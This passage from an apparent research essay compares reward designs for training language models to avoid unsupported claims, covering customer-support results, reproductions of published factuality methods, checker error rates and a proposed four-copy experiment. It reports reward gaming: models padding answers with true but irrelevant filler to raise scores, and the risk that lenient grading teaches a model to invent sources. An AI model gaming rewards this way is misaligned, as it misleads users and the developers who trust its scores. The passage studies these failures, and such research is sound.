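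An answer that repeats a mistake in the company's documents loses nothing on *p*, while an unsupported claim loses points even if it is true. The reward therefore penalises answers C and D but not A, in line with the evidence view.

In the table, an answer is "flagged" if another language model found an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a broken rule in it. The first two rows compare early versions of the reward, and the last two compare the final version with ordinary fine-tuning on selected answers by GPT-5.5.

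| Training | Text answers flagged | Customer's need met | Replied with a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Reward for coverage and support | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

So a reward for grounds can reduce unsupported claims without making a model answer less often. The first two rows are the better evidence, because the model answered equally often and the training method was the same. But the grounded models met the customer's need less often. In a live trial, however, 80.8% of conversations with the final model closed without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot, and experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversations they reviewed.

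Results on open-ended questions are less encouraging. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, and none gave a substantial improvement on a common set of tests. One was the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), whose first term is

supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1).

One supported claim scores 0.50 and ten score 0.91, so a model can score higher by adding true statements that don't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of the biographies that their version of this model wrote. On short questions from SimpleQA, their version declined to answer much less often than the untrained model, and the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from about 15% to 53%. They used only a tenth of the original training, so the published method may do better.

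Another of the five, FAITH, comes closer to treating errors according to their cause. It estimates whether the model knows a fact and whether its answer reflects that knowledge, then gives a reward of 2, 1, −1 or −2. In Amatya and colleagues' partial reproduction, the resulting model answered every SimpleQA question and got about 95% wrong. This wasn't a fair test of the idea, because they had to leave out part of the original method.

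Other designs try to close particular loopholes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives credit only if evidence supports everything in the answer, so adding extra true statements doesn't raise the reward. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains models to check claims and rewards them for finding the right evidence as well as reaching the right verdict, so a lucky guess gets less reward. *FARCA* (2026) adds a score for how well evidence supports the facts in the model's reasoning, so a wrong answer that follows from well-supported facts can be penalized less than one that follows from invented facts.

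All these methods depend on the evidence check, which can fail to find support for a claim the model didn't invent. When Amatya and colleagues compared an automatic checker with two human judges, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A heavy penalty for unsupported claims would therefore often fall on claims that had support. The problem should be smaller when a company has one set of documents and complete tool logs than when a model answers questions about anything.

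### An experiment that would test unequal penalties

None of these experiments compares penalizing honest errors less than fabrications with penalizing both equally. The closest is *MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to extract measurements from scientific papers. It used one penalty for labels such as "Fig. 1" that the model had mistaken for quantities, and another for "fabricated" strings that were not valid quantities. Removing either penalty made the models worse, but the study did not test whether one should be larger. The fabrication penalty would also miss an invented measurement in a valid form, such as "12 kg".

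Researchers could test this directly with questions that each come with a page of text. A third of the pages would give the right answer, a third would contain a planted error, and a third would leave the answer out. The researchers would then know which wrong answers were based on the page. They could train four copies of one model, all with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know".

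| Copy | Penalty for repeating the planted error | Penalty for other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient, using records | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lenient, using appearances | 0.3 if a grader who sees only the answer thinks it had grounds | 1, unless the same grader thinks it had grounds |
| Equal but milder | The average penalty from the second copy | The same |

The fourth copy is needed because leniency also lowers the average penalty, which could make a model refuse less for reasons unrelated to grounds. The researchers would have to use an algorithm that preserves the difference between the penalties. They would also need to repeat each run several times, since a model might collapse into refusal in only some runs.

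Developers could then test the copies on new subjects, measuring how often each one invents an answer when the page lacks it, declines when the page has it, and cites evidence it never saw. If the second copy declined less often than the first without inventing more answers, and the fourth did not do equally well, developers would have a reason to penalise honest errors less. If the third copy learned to make up sources, they would know to be lenient only where they have records to check.
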